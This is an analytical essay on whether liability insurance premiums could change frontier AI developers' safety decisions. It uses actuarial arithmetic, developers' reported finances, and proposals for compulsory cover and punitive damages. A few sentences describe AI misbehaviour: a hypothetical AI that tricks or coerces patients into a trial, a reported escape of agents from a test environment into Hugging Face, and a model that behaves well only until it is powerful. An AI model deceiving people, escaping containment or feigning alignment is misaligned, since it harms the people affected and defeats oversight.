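# Are Feasible Insurance Premiums Large Enough to Change Frontier AI Developers' Decisions?

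## How an insurance premium could influence a safety decision

Liability insurance pays the damages that a person or firm owes for harming others. In exchange, the policyholder pays a yearly premium. The insurer rarely covers the whole loss. A deductible leaves the first part with the policyholder, a limit caps the insurer's payment, and exclusions remove some kinds of harm from the cover. The part that the policyholder still bears is called the retained loss. Liability insurance pays most compensation for accidents. The legal economist Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, put the insurers' share of American payments for civil injury claims at over 90%.

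Insurers that pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them, and some scholars want to use that incentive to influence frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. An insurer would charge a developer more for riskier systems, so the developer could save money by making its systems safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the fullest account of when this might succeed. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not pay for the research.) Whether the saving could ever be large enough to change what developers do depends on how insurers calculate a premium and which of a developer's decisions it affects.

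### What a premium pays for

An insurer has to set its price before it knows its costs. CAS (1988), the Casualty Actuarial Society's statement of pricing principles, requires the price to cover claims, the expense of settling them, administration and the cost of capital. Capital is the money an insurer holds in case claims exceed its forecast, and the investors who supply it expect a return. The price should also include a charge for random variation around the forecast and another for the chance that the forecast itself is wrong. For a risk with hardly any claims history, the charge for a wrong forecast can be a large part of the price.

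OpenActTexts' *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of a free actuarial textbook, puts these parts into a simplified formula:

Premium = (expected claims + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

Variable expenses, such as brokers' commission, rise with the premium. The profit rate is the share of the premium that provides a return on capital, and here it can also represent the charge for uncertainty.

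An example with assumed numbers shows how the formula works. A developer buys $100 million of cover with no deductible. The insurer estimates a 2% yearly chance of a $50 million claim and a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe. The policy limit caps the insurer's share of the catastrophe at $100 million, so expected claims are $1 million a year from each kind of event, or $2 million in total. Suppose fixed expenses are $250,000, variable expenses are 15% of the premium, and the charge for capital and uncertainty is 40% of the premium. The premium is then $2.25 million ÷ 0.45, or $5 million. Of that, $2 million covers expected claims, $1 million covers expenses, and $2 million covers capital and uncertainty.

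Dividing the premium by the limit gives the rate on line, here 5%. Its inverse is the payback period, according to *Rate on line*, an entry in IRMI's insurance glossary. At 5%, twenty years of premiums would equal one full payment of the limit. Trout reports typical rates of 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for policies that cover faulty technology products and services. For catastrophic AI risks, Trout expects about 6% to 10%, and only for limits of up to a few hundred million dollars. This estimate is based on conversations with insurers about a market that barely exists, so it should be treated with caution. So should the textbook formula, which suits motor or home insurance, where an insurer holds thousands of similar and independent risks. For other kinds of insurance, the actuary's figure is only one input to the market price, according to OpenActTexts.

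Because of the policy's limit, the developer would have to pay $900 million of the catastrophe's cost itself, an expected loss of $9 million a year. The premium therefore reflects only $2 million of the $11 million total expected annual loss, less than a fifth.

### Whether to build, and how carefully

Economists who study accidents distinguish between a firm's activity level, which is how much of a risky activity it does, and its care level, which is how carefully it does it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) models both. Each time a firm engages in the activity, it spends x on care, and an accident causing harm h occurs with probability p(x). The best level of care, x*, minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The firm should then expand the activity until the benefit of doing it once more falls to x* + p(x*)h. A trucking company's activity level is the number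 of miles it drives, and its care level is how carefully it drives them. A frontier developer's activity level includes whether it trains or releases a model at all, and its care level includes testing, security and monitoring.

The whole premium affects activity, because a developer that never releases the model never pays it. Care depends on the smaller premium differential, which is the difference in price between a safer and a less safe policyholder with the same cover. If a safety measure halved the chance of both events in the example with the $5 million premium, expected claims would fall to $1 million. The same formula would then give a premium of about $2.8 million, so the differential would be about $2.2 million.

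Now assume that the model brings in $1 billion a year. A $5 million premium is half a percent of that, and no developer would cancel a release to avoid it. But the premium could still lead the developer to adopt the safety measure. If the measure costs $1.5 million, a $2.2 million saving on the premium more than covers it. The $1 billion doesn't affect this comparison because the developer earns it either way.

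A very large charge can also have no effect on care if careful and careless firms pay the same. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, a US compensation scheme, gets its main income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. The tax may discourage a company from shipping oil but gives it no reason to ship more safely, and Trout ranks this type of fund worst for encouraging care. Comparing premiums with revenue can therefore help predict how much of an activity firms will undertake, but it reveals very little about how carefully they will do it.

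Revenue does matter if a safety measure delays a release, because the developer loses the income the model would have earned in the meantime. That lost income is a cost of adopting the measure, and it can be much larger than the price of the measure itself.

### The decision rule

A developer that seeks profit will adopt a safety measure if

C < ΔP + ΔR + B

C is the full cost of the measure, including delay. ΔP is the premium saved, ΔR is the fall in the expected retained loss, and B is any other private benefit, such as fewer outages or more trust from customers. In the running example, ΔP is $2.2 million. Halving the chance of catastrophe also halves the expected retained loss, so ΔR is $4.5 million. The measure is therefore worth adopting if C is no more than about $6.7 million plus B. Two-thirds of the $6.7 million comes from the fall in retained losses, which the insurer would not pay.

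Shavell uses a smaller example to show how each term in the rule can fall to zero. A precaution costs $1,000 and lowers the yearly chance of a $100,000 harm from 10% to 7%. It prevents $3,000 of expected harm, more than it costs, so society is better off. The table applies the rule to those figures for someone who must pay for all the harm they cause and gets no other benefit (B = 0).

| Situation | ΔP | ΔR | Takes the $1,000 precaution? |
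|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, ample assets | $0 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, insurer sees the precaution | $3,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Full cover, insurer cannot see it | $0 | $0 | No |
| $60,000 of cover, insurer cannot see it | $0 | $1,200 | Yes |
| No insurance, assets of only $20,000 | $0 | $600 | No |
| Assets of $20,000, compulsory full cover, insurer sees the precaution | $3,000 | $0 | Yes |

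### What insurance adds to liability

A party with ample assets faces the same $3,000 incentive whether it is uninsured or fully insured by an insurer that can see the precaution. The incentives match because, when the premium exactly equals expected claims, each dollar of expected loss that a policy removes from the retained loss is added to the premium, so ΔP + ΔR is the same at any policy limit. Perfectly priced insurance therefore only restores the incentive that liability already provided. Trout accepts this and adds that fair premiums alone would do nothing about a race for market share, because each firm would face the same trade-off as before.

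Real premiums include more than expected claims, which can make the incentive somewhat stronger. In the running example, each dollar off expected claims takes $2.22 off the premium, because the insurer sets its other charges as percentages. An uninsured developer would gain $5.5 million a year from the safety measure, while the insured one gains $6.7 million. The extra $1.2 million depends on the insurer cutting its charge for uncertainty in proportion to its estimate of claims, which it may well refuse to do for a new measure with no record of preventing accidents.

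The gains from insurance are larger where liability alone gives firms too little reason to be careful. The classic case is the judgment-proof firm, which could not pay the full damages a court might award and so ignores the part it cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not and then spend too little on running it safely. It also has little reason to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. In Shavell's model, such a party buys no insurance if it cares only about its average financial outcome. Proposals to solve the problem with insurance therefore usually make coverage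 compulsory. Whether a particular frontier developer is judgment-proof depends on how its assets and its ability to raise more compare with the damages from the catastrophe in question.

Managers can neglect a liability that their company could easily pay, because they hold a post for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, while a rare disaster will probably happen under a successor. Such a manager gives ΔR almost no weight. A premium turns part of that remote loss into a bill due this year. Trout counts this neglect among the main problems insurance could correct.

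Developers may also underestimate the danger. People tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, and founders of technology companies are more optimistic than most. Competition may select for the same error. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. Insurance replaces the developer's estimate with the insurer's. That helps only if the insurer's estimate is better, and neither side has much data on frontier AI accidents. Trout replies that insurers at least have to investigate such risks, since pricing them is their business. This is plausible for dangers that someone has already identified, but in Trout's own case studies, insurers priced nuclear accidents fairly well and completely failed to anticipate the attacks of 11 September 2001.

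Even with full cover and a well-informed insurer, a premium can leave out some of the harm a developer causes. A liability policy pays what courts award, so the insurer has no reason to charge for harm that victims cannot trace to a developer or never sue over. Shavell finds that compulsory cover does not correct this. The negligence rule creates a similar problem. Under that rule, a firm owes nothing if it took the care a court requires, so the harm that careful firms still cause is largely left out of their premiums, and they do too much of the activity that causes it.

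### Moral hazard

Insurance can also weaken a policyholder's incentive to avoid a loss, because someone else will pay for it. This is called moral hazard. In terms of the rule, cover shrinks ΔR, and if the insurer cannot see what the policyholder does, no ΔP replaces it. If the cover is also full, both terms are zero. The worry is old, and many people in the early nineteenth century thought liability insurance was immoral. The Soviet Union later banned it.

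Insurers can reduce moral hazard in several ways. They can leave part of the risk with the policyholder, as with the $60,000 policy in the table. The uncovered $40,000 makes the precaution worth taking, so the insurer can expect the policyholder to take it and charge $4,200, compared with $10,000 for full cover. Insurers can also inspect policyholders, or write a standard of care into the contract and refuse a claim if the policyholder fell below it. In Shavell's analysis, such a clause works as well as seeing the precaution in advance. Trout concedes in a 2024 paper that the standard tools reduce moral hazard but don't remove it.

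The effect of insurance on safety therefore depends heavily on what the insurer can observe, especially where the law requires firms to buy cover. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe care, and to weaken them when insurers cannot. His 1986 paper suggests that an insurer can cheaply check whether a utility has installed a safety device, but will struggle to judge how well the utility trains its operators. Insurers of frontier developers would probably face the same problem. They could confirm that a developer ran a given test before release, but would find it much harder to know how seriously the staff took a worrying result.

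The premium must also go to an insurer that the company doesn't own. Many large firms own a captive, an insurance company that insures its owner. If the developer in the running example bought its policy from its own captive, the $5 million would stay within the group. The safety measure would still cut the premium by $2.2 million, but the captive would take in $2.2 million less. The group would gain only the $5.5 million fall in its expected losses, the same as if it had no insurance. The same people would also estimate the risk, with the same blind spots. Trout expects the largest AI companies to meet any insurance requirement this way if the law allows it, and concludes that such captives would "do little or nothing" about short-sighted or overconfident decisions.

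A captive can pass some of its risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. The premiums it pays them leave the group, so a reinsurer that charged less for safer models would create a real ΔP on the reinsured portion. Unlike a captive, a mutual is owned jointly by its policyholders. They pay for one another's disasters, so each has a reason to watch how carefully the others work.

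## The view that premiums are too small to matter

The safety measure in the running example saved its developer $2.2 million a year in premiums. Sceptics reply that nobody at a company like Anthropic would change a plan for that amount. Their case rests mostly on comparing what the developers earn with the price of the cover they seem to hold. Anthropic's earnings are now public, but the evidence on cover comes from one press report, which includes a dispute over the main figure, and the price is an assumption.

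### What the developers earn and owe

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 for its public share offering, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. At that rate, annual revenue would be $67.8 billion, or about $7.7 million an hour.

Anthropic's operating expenses came to $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blamed this mainly on computing power that it rents at short notice and high prices. Without share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about 15% of revenue.

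The net loss is much worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) attributes most of it to accounting. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became worth more as the company's value rose, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

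Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity on September 30, counting cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had since received about $91.6 billion from its public offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The total is about $264 billion, before subtracting fees and any spending since September. The offering price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

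OpenAI is private, so its figures come from leaks and press reports. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, describes a funding round that could grow to $20 billion. The operating loss in the table is the Wall Street Journal's figure, as reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

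| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Spending commitments | $895.4 billion | over $665 billion |

The commitments are mostly for chips, data centres and other computing infrastructure. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales its cloud partners make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through its partners.

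Other frontier developers are at least as large. Oreskovic reports that SpaceX, which makes AI models as well as rockets, listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Google and Meta have huge search and social-media businesses, so an insurance bill would be even harder to notice in their accounts.

### The cover they hold

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, working with the insurance broker Aon, had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Dey's summary for Reuters, another person disputed the figure and said the true amount was significantly lower. The newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI could lose in the lawsuits it faced. Reuters could not verify the report, which is now more than a year old. The $300 million is best treated as the upper end of what OpenAI held in late 2025.

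According to the same story, OpenAI had considered self-insurance, which would mean setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and had also discussed a captive insurer. Neither arrangement would expose OpenAI to an outside insurer's price.

The Reuters account gives no policy limit for Anthropic. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company told investors its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Without a cap, the amount owed can exceed any policy limit, and the excess would be part of Anthropic's retained loss.

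Anthropic has already had one loss much larger than $300 million. A group of authors sued it for training its Claude models on pirated books, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A federal judge approved the deal in July 2026 (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Sellers says insurance did not cover the whole sum, and the Financial Times had reported earlier that Anthropic was partly using its own funds for potential settlements. Directors' and officers' cover, a common policy that pays when someone sues a company's leaders, may have been of little use. Abrams (2025), discussing the case, points out that such cover often excludes intellectual property disputes. The final $450 million fell due within 30 days of Anthropic's share offering (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026).

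The judge gave preliminary approval to the $1.5 billion copyright settlement in September 2025, when that was more than Anthropic earned in a quarter. A year later it was about eight days of sales. Copyright claims differ from safety accidents, and a court might treat an accident far more harshly. Still, Anthropic absorbed a loss five times the largest policy reported for OpenAI, and investors later valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

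### The base case

Suppose Anthropic holds $300 million of cover, the upper figure for OpenAI, at a rate on line of 5%, which makes its premium $15 million a year. A 20% discount for taking an extra safety measure would save it $3 million a year. Both percentages are assumptions.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns the whole premium in just under two hours and the discount in about 23 minutes. The table repeats the calculation at a lower and a higher rate.

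| Rate on line | Yearly premium | Share of annualised revenue | Sales time equal to the premium | 20% discount | Sales time equal to the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3 million | 0.004% | 23 minutes | $0.6 million | 5 minutes |
| 5% | $15 million | 0.02% | 2 hours | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| 10% | $30 million | 0.04% | 4 hours | $6 million | 46 minutes |

Trout's ranges give some idea of which row is realistic. If insurers treated a frontier developer like an ordinary technology company, 1% would be a normal price, since policies covering faulty technology products and services cost 0.3% to 3% of the limit. Cyber insurance is cheaper, and at its usual rates $300 million of cover would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million. The 10% row is the top of the range that Trout expects for catastrophic AI risks. The assumed 5% is between that figure and the 3% maximum for technology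 policies.

Directors' and officers' insurance is a separate expense, and Sellers reports that its cost is rising for Anthropic. A listed company buys it largely because shareholders may sue if the share price falls. Safer models would remove some causes of such lawsuits, but not most, so only part of the premium could vary with safety.

The sceptics' conclusion hardly depends on the premium rate. No sensible buyer pays more for a year's cover than the policy could pay out, so the premium for $300 million of cover has to be below $300 million. Even a $300 million premium would equal only 39 hours of Anthropic's sales. The accounting of cloud sales also matters little. On the deliberately extreme assumption that half of Anthropic's reported revenue really belonged to its partners, the $15 million premium would equal four hours of sales instead of two.

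Profit is arguably a better measure than revenue, because most revenue is spent on computing and staff, but it leads to much the same conclusion. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, at 15% of revenue, runs at about $10 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take 13 hours to earn an amount equal to the premium and under three hours to earn an amount equal to the discount. OpenAI has no operating profit, but its revenue is $50 billion a year, so the premium equals 2.6 hours of revenue and the discount about half an hour.

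Anthropic's other decisions involve far larger sums. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and discounts to customers took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, which is 200 times the yearly safety discount. Investors' opinions matter even more. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 0.1% change in the share price changes the company's value by $1.5 billion, or 500 times the discount. An executive who thought that a safety measure would slightly worry or reassure investors would have good reason to ignore the premium.

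The gap between premiums and revenue has also widened quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, a $15 million premium would have equalled almost a full day of Anthropic's sales. Revenue has grown twelvefold since then. At the same rate on line, cover would have had to grow twelvefold too for the premium to remain the same share of revenue.

### Why a company this rich would insure at all

People pay more than their expected claims to insure against losses they could not comfortably bear. In the example with the $5 million premium, 40% of the premium went towards expected claims. If the same is true of the $15 million premium, Anthropic pays $6 million a year for expected claims and $9 million for the insurer's expenses, capital and uncertainty. In return, it avoids a loss of at most $300 million, or about 0.2% of the liquidity it had in September. With every figure divided by a million, this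 is equivalent to a household with $147,000 in savings paying $15 a year to insure a $300 phone. Few financial advisers would recommend that policy, although some households buy it.

A company might still want insurance because a large customer requires it, or because its directors will not serve without it. Those reasons justify a modest policy, and therefore a small premium.

Insurance also adds little to the incentives of a company that can pay for its own accidents. If a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of a $1.5 billion loss, the size of the copyright settlement, from 2% to 1%, it prevents $15 million a year in expected losses. With $300 million of cover, the developer's expected retained loss falls by $12 million and the insurer's expected claims fall by $3 million. If the insurer passes on exactly that $3 million, the developer gets the 20% discount of the base case, and its total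 saving from the measure is $15 million, the same as without insurance. Halving the premium would save the developer $7.5 million, which is still less than an hour of Anthropic's sales.

Sceptics can add that developers know their risks better than any insurer does. A developer has its own test results, incident records and unreleased models, while an insurer sees what the developer chooses to show it. Anthropic's prospectus partly supports this. In it, the company warns that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the capacity to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

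When insurers cannot tell safe customers from risky ones, they can drive the safest away, a problem called adverse selection. Imagine two developers that want the same $300 million of cover. One would cause $2 million of claims in an average year and the other $10 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart expects $6 million of claims a year from each, and if claims are 40% of the price, it charges each $15 million. The safer developer knows that this is more than seven times its expected claims, and it can easily afford to go without insurance. If it leaves, the insurer must raise the riskier developer's price to $25 million. A voluntary market could therefore lose the developers that a safety discount is supposed to reward.

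The argument from wealth is convincing for losses of a few hundred million dollars, and the copyright settlement suggests that it holds for a billion or two, but it is doubtful for much larger losses. Anthropic's $264 billion is less than a third of what it has committed to spend, so the money already has a purpose. A disaster that led to enormous damages would probably also scare off customers and investors, making it hardest for the company to raise money when it needed the most. OpenAI has less room, because the $11 billion it reportedly raised in November would cover about one quarter's operating loss. That makes investors' money an unreliable reserve for lawsuits.

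The argument from knowledge has a different weakness, which is that knowing more about a risk does not guarantee a better estimate of it, particularly for founders who tend to be optimistic and whose companies profit from releasing the product. Mowshowitz, who thinks the dangers of AI are grave, reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing them down considerably. A prospectus is a sales document that lawyers have checked line by line, so it may not reflect what the company's leaders believe. But it shows why an outsider might not want to rely on a developer's own account of its risks.

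### What the arithmetic leaves out

The sceptics are clearly right that a $3 million discount, equal to two hours of Anthropic's sales, will not persuade the company to cancel a model, train fewer models or leave the business. But the discount still pays for an extra precaution that costs $1 million, however large the company's revenue.

The discount could matter most where managers neglect remote losses. In the example of the $1.5 billion loss, most of the safety measure's benefit was a $12 million fall in the expected retained loss, which such managers may ignore. But the $3 million discount appears in next year's budget, so it may be their only financial reason to act. It is enough to justify any measure that costs less than $3 million a year.

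Assuming a security engineer costs $1 million a year in pay and shares, $3 million would fund three of them. A saving of that size may also matter more to the head of a small security or testing team than to a company with $67.8 billion of revenue, and it might help to win an argument over the team's budget.

Even so, a discount could change only a narrow range of decisions. A $3 million discount makes a difference only when a measure's other benefits fall short of its cost by less than $3 million. Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year. If the company expects $8 million of other benefits, the discount makes the measure worthwhile. If it expects only $5 million, it would still turn the measure down, and if it expects $11 million, it would adopt the measure without the discount.

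If a company that spends $17.5 billion a quarter has left a $3 million precaution undone, money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The staff who could do the work may be busy with the next model, or managers may fear that it would slow a release, and a delay can cost far more than the precaution. A $3 million discount does little about either problem. It would work better on precautions that nobody at the company opposes but that it hasn't got round to, and some of those may well be worth having.

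The base case also assumes the $300 million limit, and the arithmetic depends on it. At a 5% rate on line, every additional $1 billion of cover would add $50 million to the yearly premium and $10 million to the value of a 20% discount. Some sceptics, such as the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff, instead draw on the record of cyber insurance, and their argument does not depend on the limit.

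## The view that compulsory catastrophe cover would make premiums large enough

The $15 million premium in the base case is small because it buys only $300 million of cover. Supporters of compulsory catastrophe cover can accept the sceptics' arithmetic but reject their conclusion, because the premium could become one of frontier developers' larger costs if the law made them insure against damages of $100 billion or more.

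### How the premium grows with the limit

In the running example, $100 million of cover cost $5 million a year, and halving the risk cut the premium by $2.2 million. Suppose the limit rises to $1 billion, enough to pay for the whole catastrophe. Expected claims rise from $2 million to $11 million a year, the same formula gives a premium of $25 million, and halving the risk now cuts the premium by $12.2 million. The developer's total gain from the safety measure rises less, from $6.7 million to $12.2 million, because under the smaller policy the measure also reduced its expected uninsured losses by $4.5 million.

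Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy this much cover voluntarily, so Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants legislators to require it (*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, 2026).

The table shows the premiums for much larger policies, with each premium's share of Anthropic's $67.8 billion annualised revenue in brackets. The rates on line are assumptions. Trout's estimate of 6% to 10% was for far smaller limits, so it is weak evidence about prices at this scale.

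| Cover | Premium at 1% (assumed) | Premium at 5% (assumed) | Premium at 10% (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion (0.15%) | $0.5 billion (0.7%) | $1 billion (1.5%) |
| $100 billion | $1 billion (1.5%) | $5 billion (7%) | $10 billion (15%) |
| $200 billion | $2 billion (3%) | $10 billion (15%) | $20 billion (29%) |

A $10 billion premium would roughly equal Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for a year. The company has committed to spend $70 billion before September 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), and the premium would be a seventh of that. A 20% safety discount would save $2 billion a year, which would pay for 2,000 security engineers instead of three at the $1 million salary assumed earlier.

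Compulsory cover produces amounts this large only if limits are in the hundreds of billions of dollars and the rate stays high as the limit grows. With $10 billion of cover at 5%, the discount is $100 million, or about 13 hours of Anthropic's sales. It is doubtful that the rate would stay at 5% for much larger limits. If claims are 40% of the price, as in the running example, a 5% rate means the insurer expects to pay out 2% of the limit each year. For a $200 billion policy, that is equivalent to one developer causing a $200 billion disaster every fifty years.

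Small disasters are usually more likely than enormous ones, so the last $100 billion of cover should cost less than the first. If there is a 3% yearly chance that damages use up the first $10 billion, a 1% chance that they use up the next $90 billion, and a 0.3% chance that they use up the final $100 billion, expected claims are $1.5 billion, ignoring partial losses. The premium is $3.75 billion, which is a rate on line of 1.9% and equals 5.5% of Anthropic's revenue. An insurer might charge a higher multiple of expected claims for the least likely losses, because it knows least about them, and that would raise the premium.

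### Widening what developers owe

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so even a compulsory policy with a very high limit would be cheap if victims rarely won in court. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore starts with the law of damages. A summary of that paper, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, identifies two gaps in American law.

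One is the need to prove negligence. A victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped and that would have prevented the injury. Nobody may know of such a precaution for a system whose behaviour its makers can't predict, and courts don't count "not building it" as one. Weil would apply strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts already do this for abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Courts or state legislatures could add the training and release of unpredictable AI systems to that category. Premiums would then reflect the harm that careful developers still cause, which the negligence rule mostly leaves out.

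The other gap is harm that no court could make anyone pay for, because it would bankrupt the developer and its insurers or leave nobody alive to sue. Weil's answer is to charge for that danger when a smaller accident reveals it. The charge would take the form of punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's own losses. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for each victim's share:

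S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect compensation. CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is the total expected compensation for all victims. EP measures how much precautions against the victim's kind of injury also reduce the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the danger, and 0.2 if they reduce the danger by only 10%. EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

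Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks or coerces patients into joining. Some fall ill and sue. Suppose that releasing the system also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, N is $80 billion. If EP equals EA, a patient who suffered $1 million of the $100 million in total injuries would receive $800 million in punitive damages. All the patients together would receive $80 billion, which is more than Anthropic's annualised revenue.

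Because the awards always add up to N, a developer could not reduce the total by making small accidents rarer while leaving the larger danger untouched. It would have to eliminate the small accidents altogether. Weil concedes, in replies to readers of the summary, that this is a real weakness, because punitive damages will not much deter a developer whose leaders expect few near misses or none.

The formula defines CT as the harm the developer's conduct could be expected to cause, but Weil suggests estimating it from the harm that actually occurred. If a near miss had only a 10% chance of happening, using actual harm makes the developer's expected bill a tenth of N, when the aim was to charge it N on average. Using expected harm avoids this, but the award after a near miss could then be ten times N.

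A jury would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests testing whether a model is capable of taking each route to catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil adds that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody states it. That is true, but a rule requiring better security can still be justified if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, while an $80 billion damages award can't. Some American states, including California, also bar insurers from paying punitive damages. In those states, the awards would increase the loss the developer bears itself but not its premium.

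Compulsory insurance is partly a remedy for the near-miss problem. Weil's summary suggests that required cover should rise with a system's dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before release. A developer could then go ahead only after persuading an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, even if its leaders thought the danger was imaginary.

Weil's 2026 article applies this to a dispute over who should check frontier developers' safety. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. Weil objects that an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer has less reason to be lenient because it has to pay the claims. Under Weil's alternative, the government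 would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and the insurers would judge how safe the models were.

Weil thinks that an industry able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford premiums in proportion to its risks. If a developer can't afford them and has to slow down, "that is the system working". Insurers would also charge extra when they couldn't tell how dangerous a system was, giving developers a financial reason to make their models easier to examine.

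Yet Weil does not expect the premium to reflect the worst disasters. An insurer facing a loss far beyond its capital is judgment-proof too, so it has no more reason than a paid auditor to price that loss properly. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any private insurer could pay. The requirement would therefore cover only what Weil calls the "insurable layer", the losses that private capital can pay.

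For larger losses, Weil suggests a government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance, or making rival developers pay part of the damages. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a version of the second option in which each rival's share of the unpaid damages depends on how risky it is, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Each developer would then have a financial stake in its competitors' safety.

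Weil also expects precautions against insurable losses to reduce uninsurable ones, because better security and containment help with both. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a much worse accident could begin the same way. The argument is less convincing for a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so, because such a model might cause no insurable losses beforehand.

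Congress has begun to consider broader liability for AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse of those models. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Neither step would require developers to buy insurance, but developers must face liability before insurers can set a premium for covering it.

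### Trout's cap of about $200 billion

Trout's 2024 paper also proposes strict liability, but with a cap. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer's liability would be exclusive, so victims could not also sue its customers or suppliers. Otherwise a single disaster could produce claims on dozens of policies, and insurers would have to limit what they sold to each company. Trout takes these features from American nuclear law.

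The ceiling exists partly because insurers need to know the most they could lose, and partly because Trout thinks unlimited cover would be too expensive for an industry that could do a lot of good. Trout also argues that, beyond some point, more liability doesn't make developers more careful. A cap "much greater than e.g. $200B" would probably just lead them to scale back their activity.

An example with assumed numbers shows when that would be true. Suppose a disaster whose damages reach the cap has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The measure prevents expected losses of $1 billion a year if the cap is $200 billion, and $2.5 billion a year if it is $500 billion. If every useful measure costs less than $1 billion a year, the developer adopts them all under the lower cap, and the higher cap only raises the cost of doing business. But if the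 only way to halve the risk is to rebuild the developer's data centres to keep out foreign spies, at $2 billion a year, the developer has a financial reason to do so under the higher cap but not the lower one.

In this example, Trout's claim therefore depends on developers running out of worthwhile precautions at around $1 billion a year. The paper says that safety spending to prevent rare, extreme losses probably responds little to the size of the liability, but it offers no estimate, so the $200 billion is best read as an illustration.

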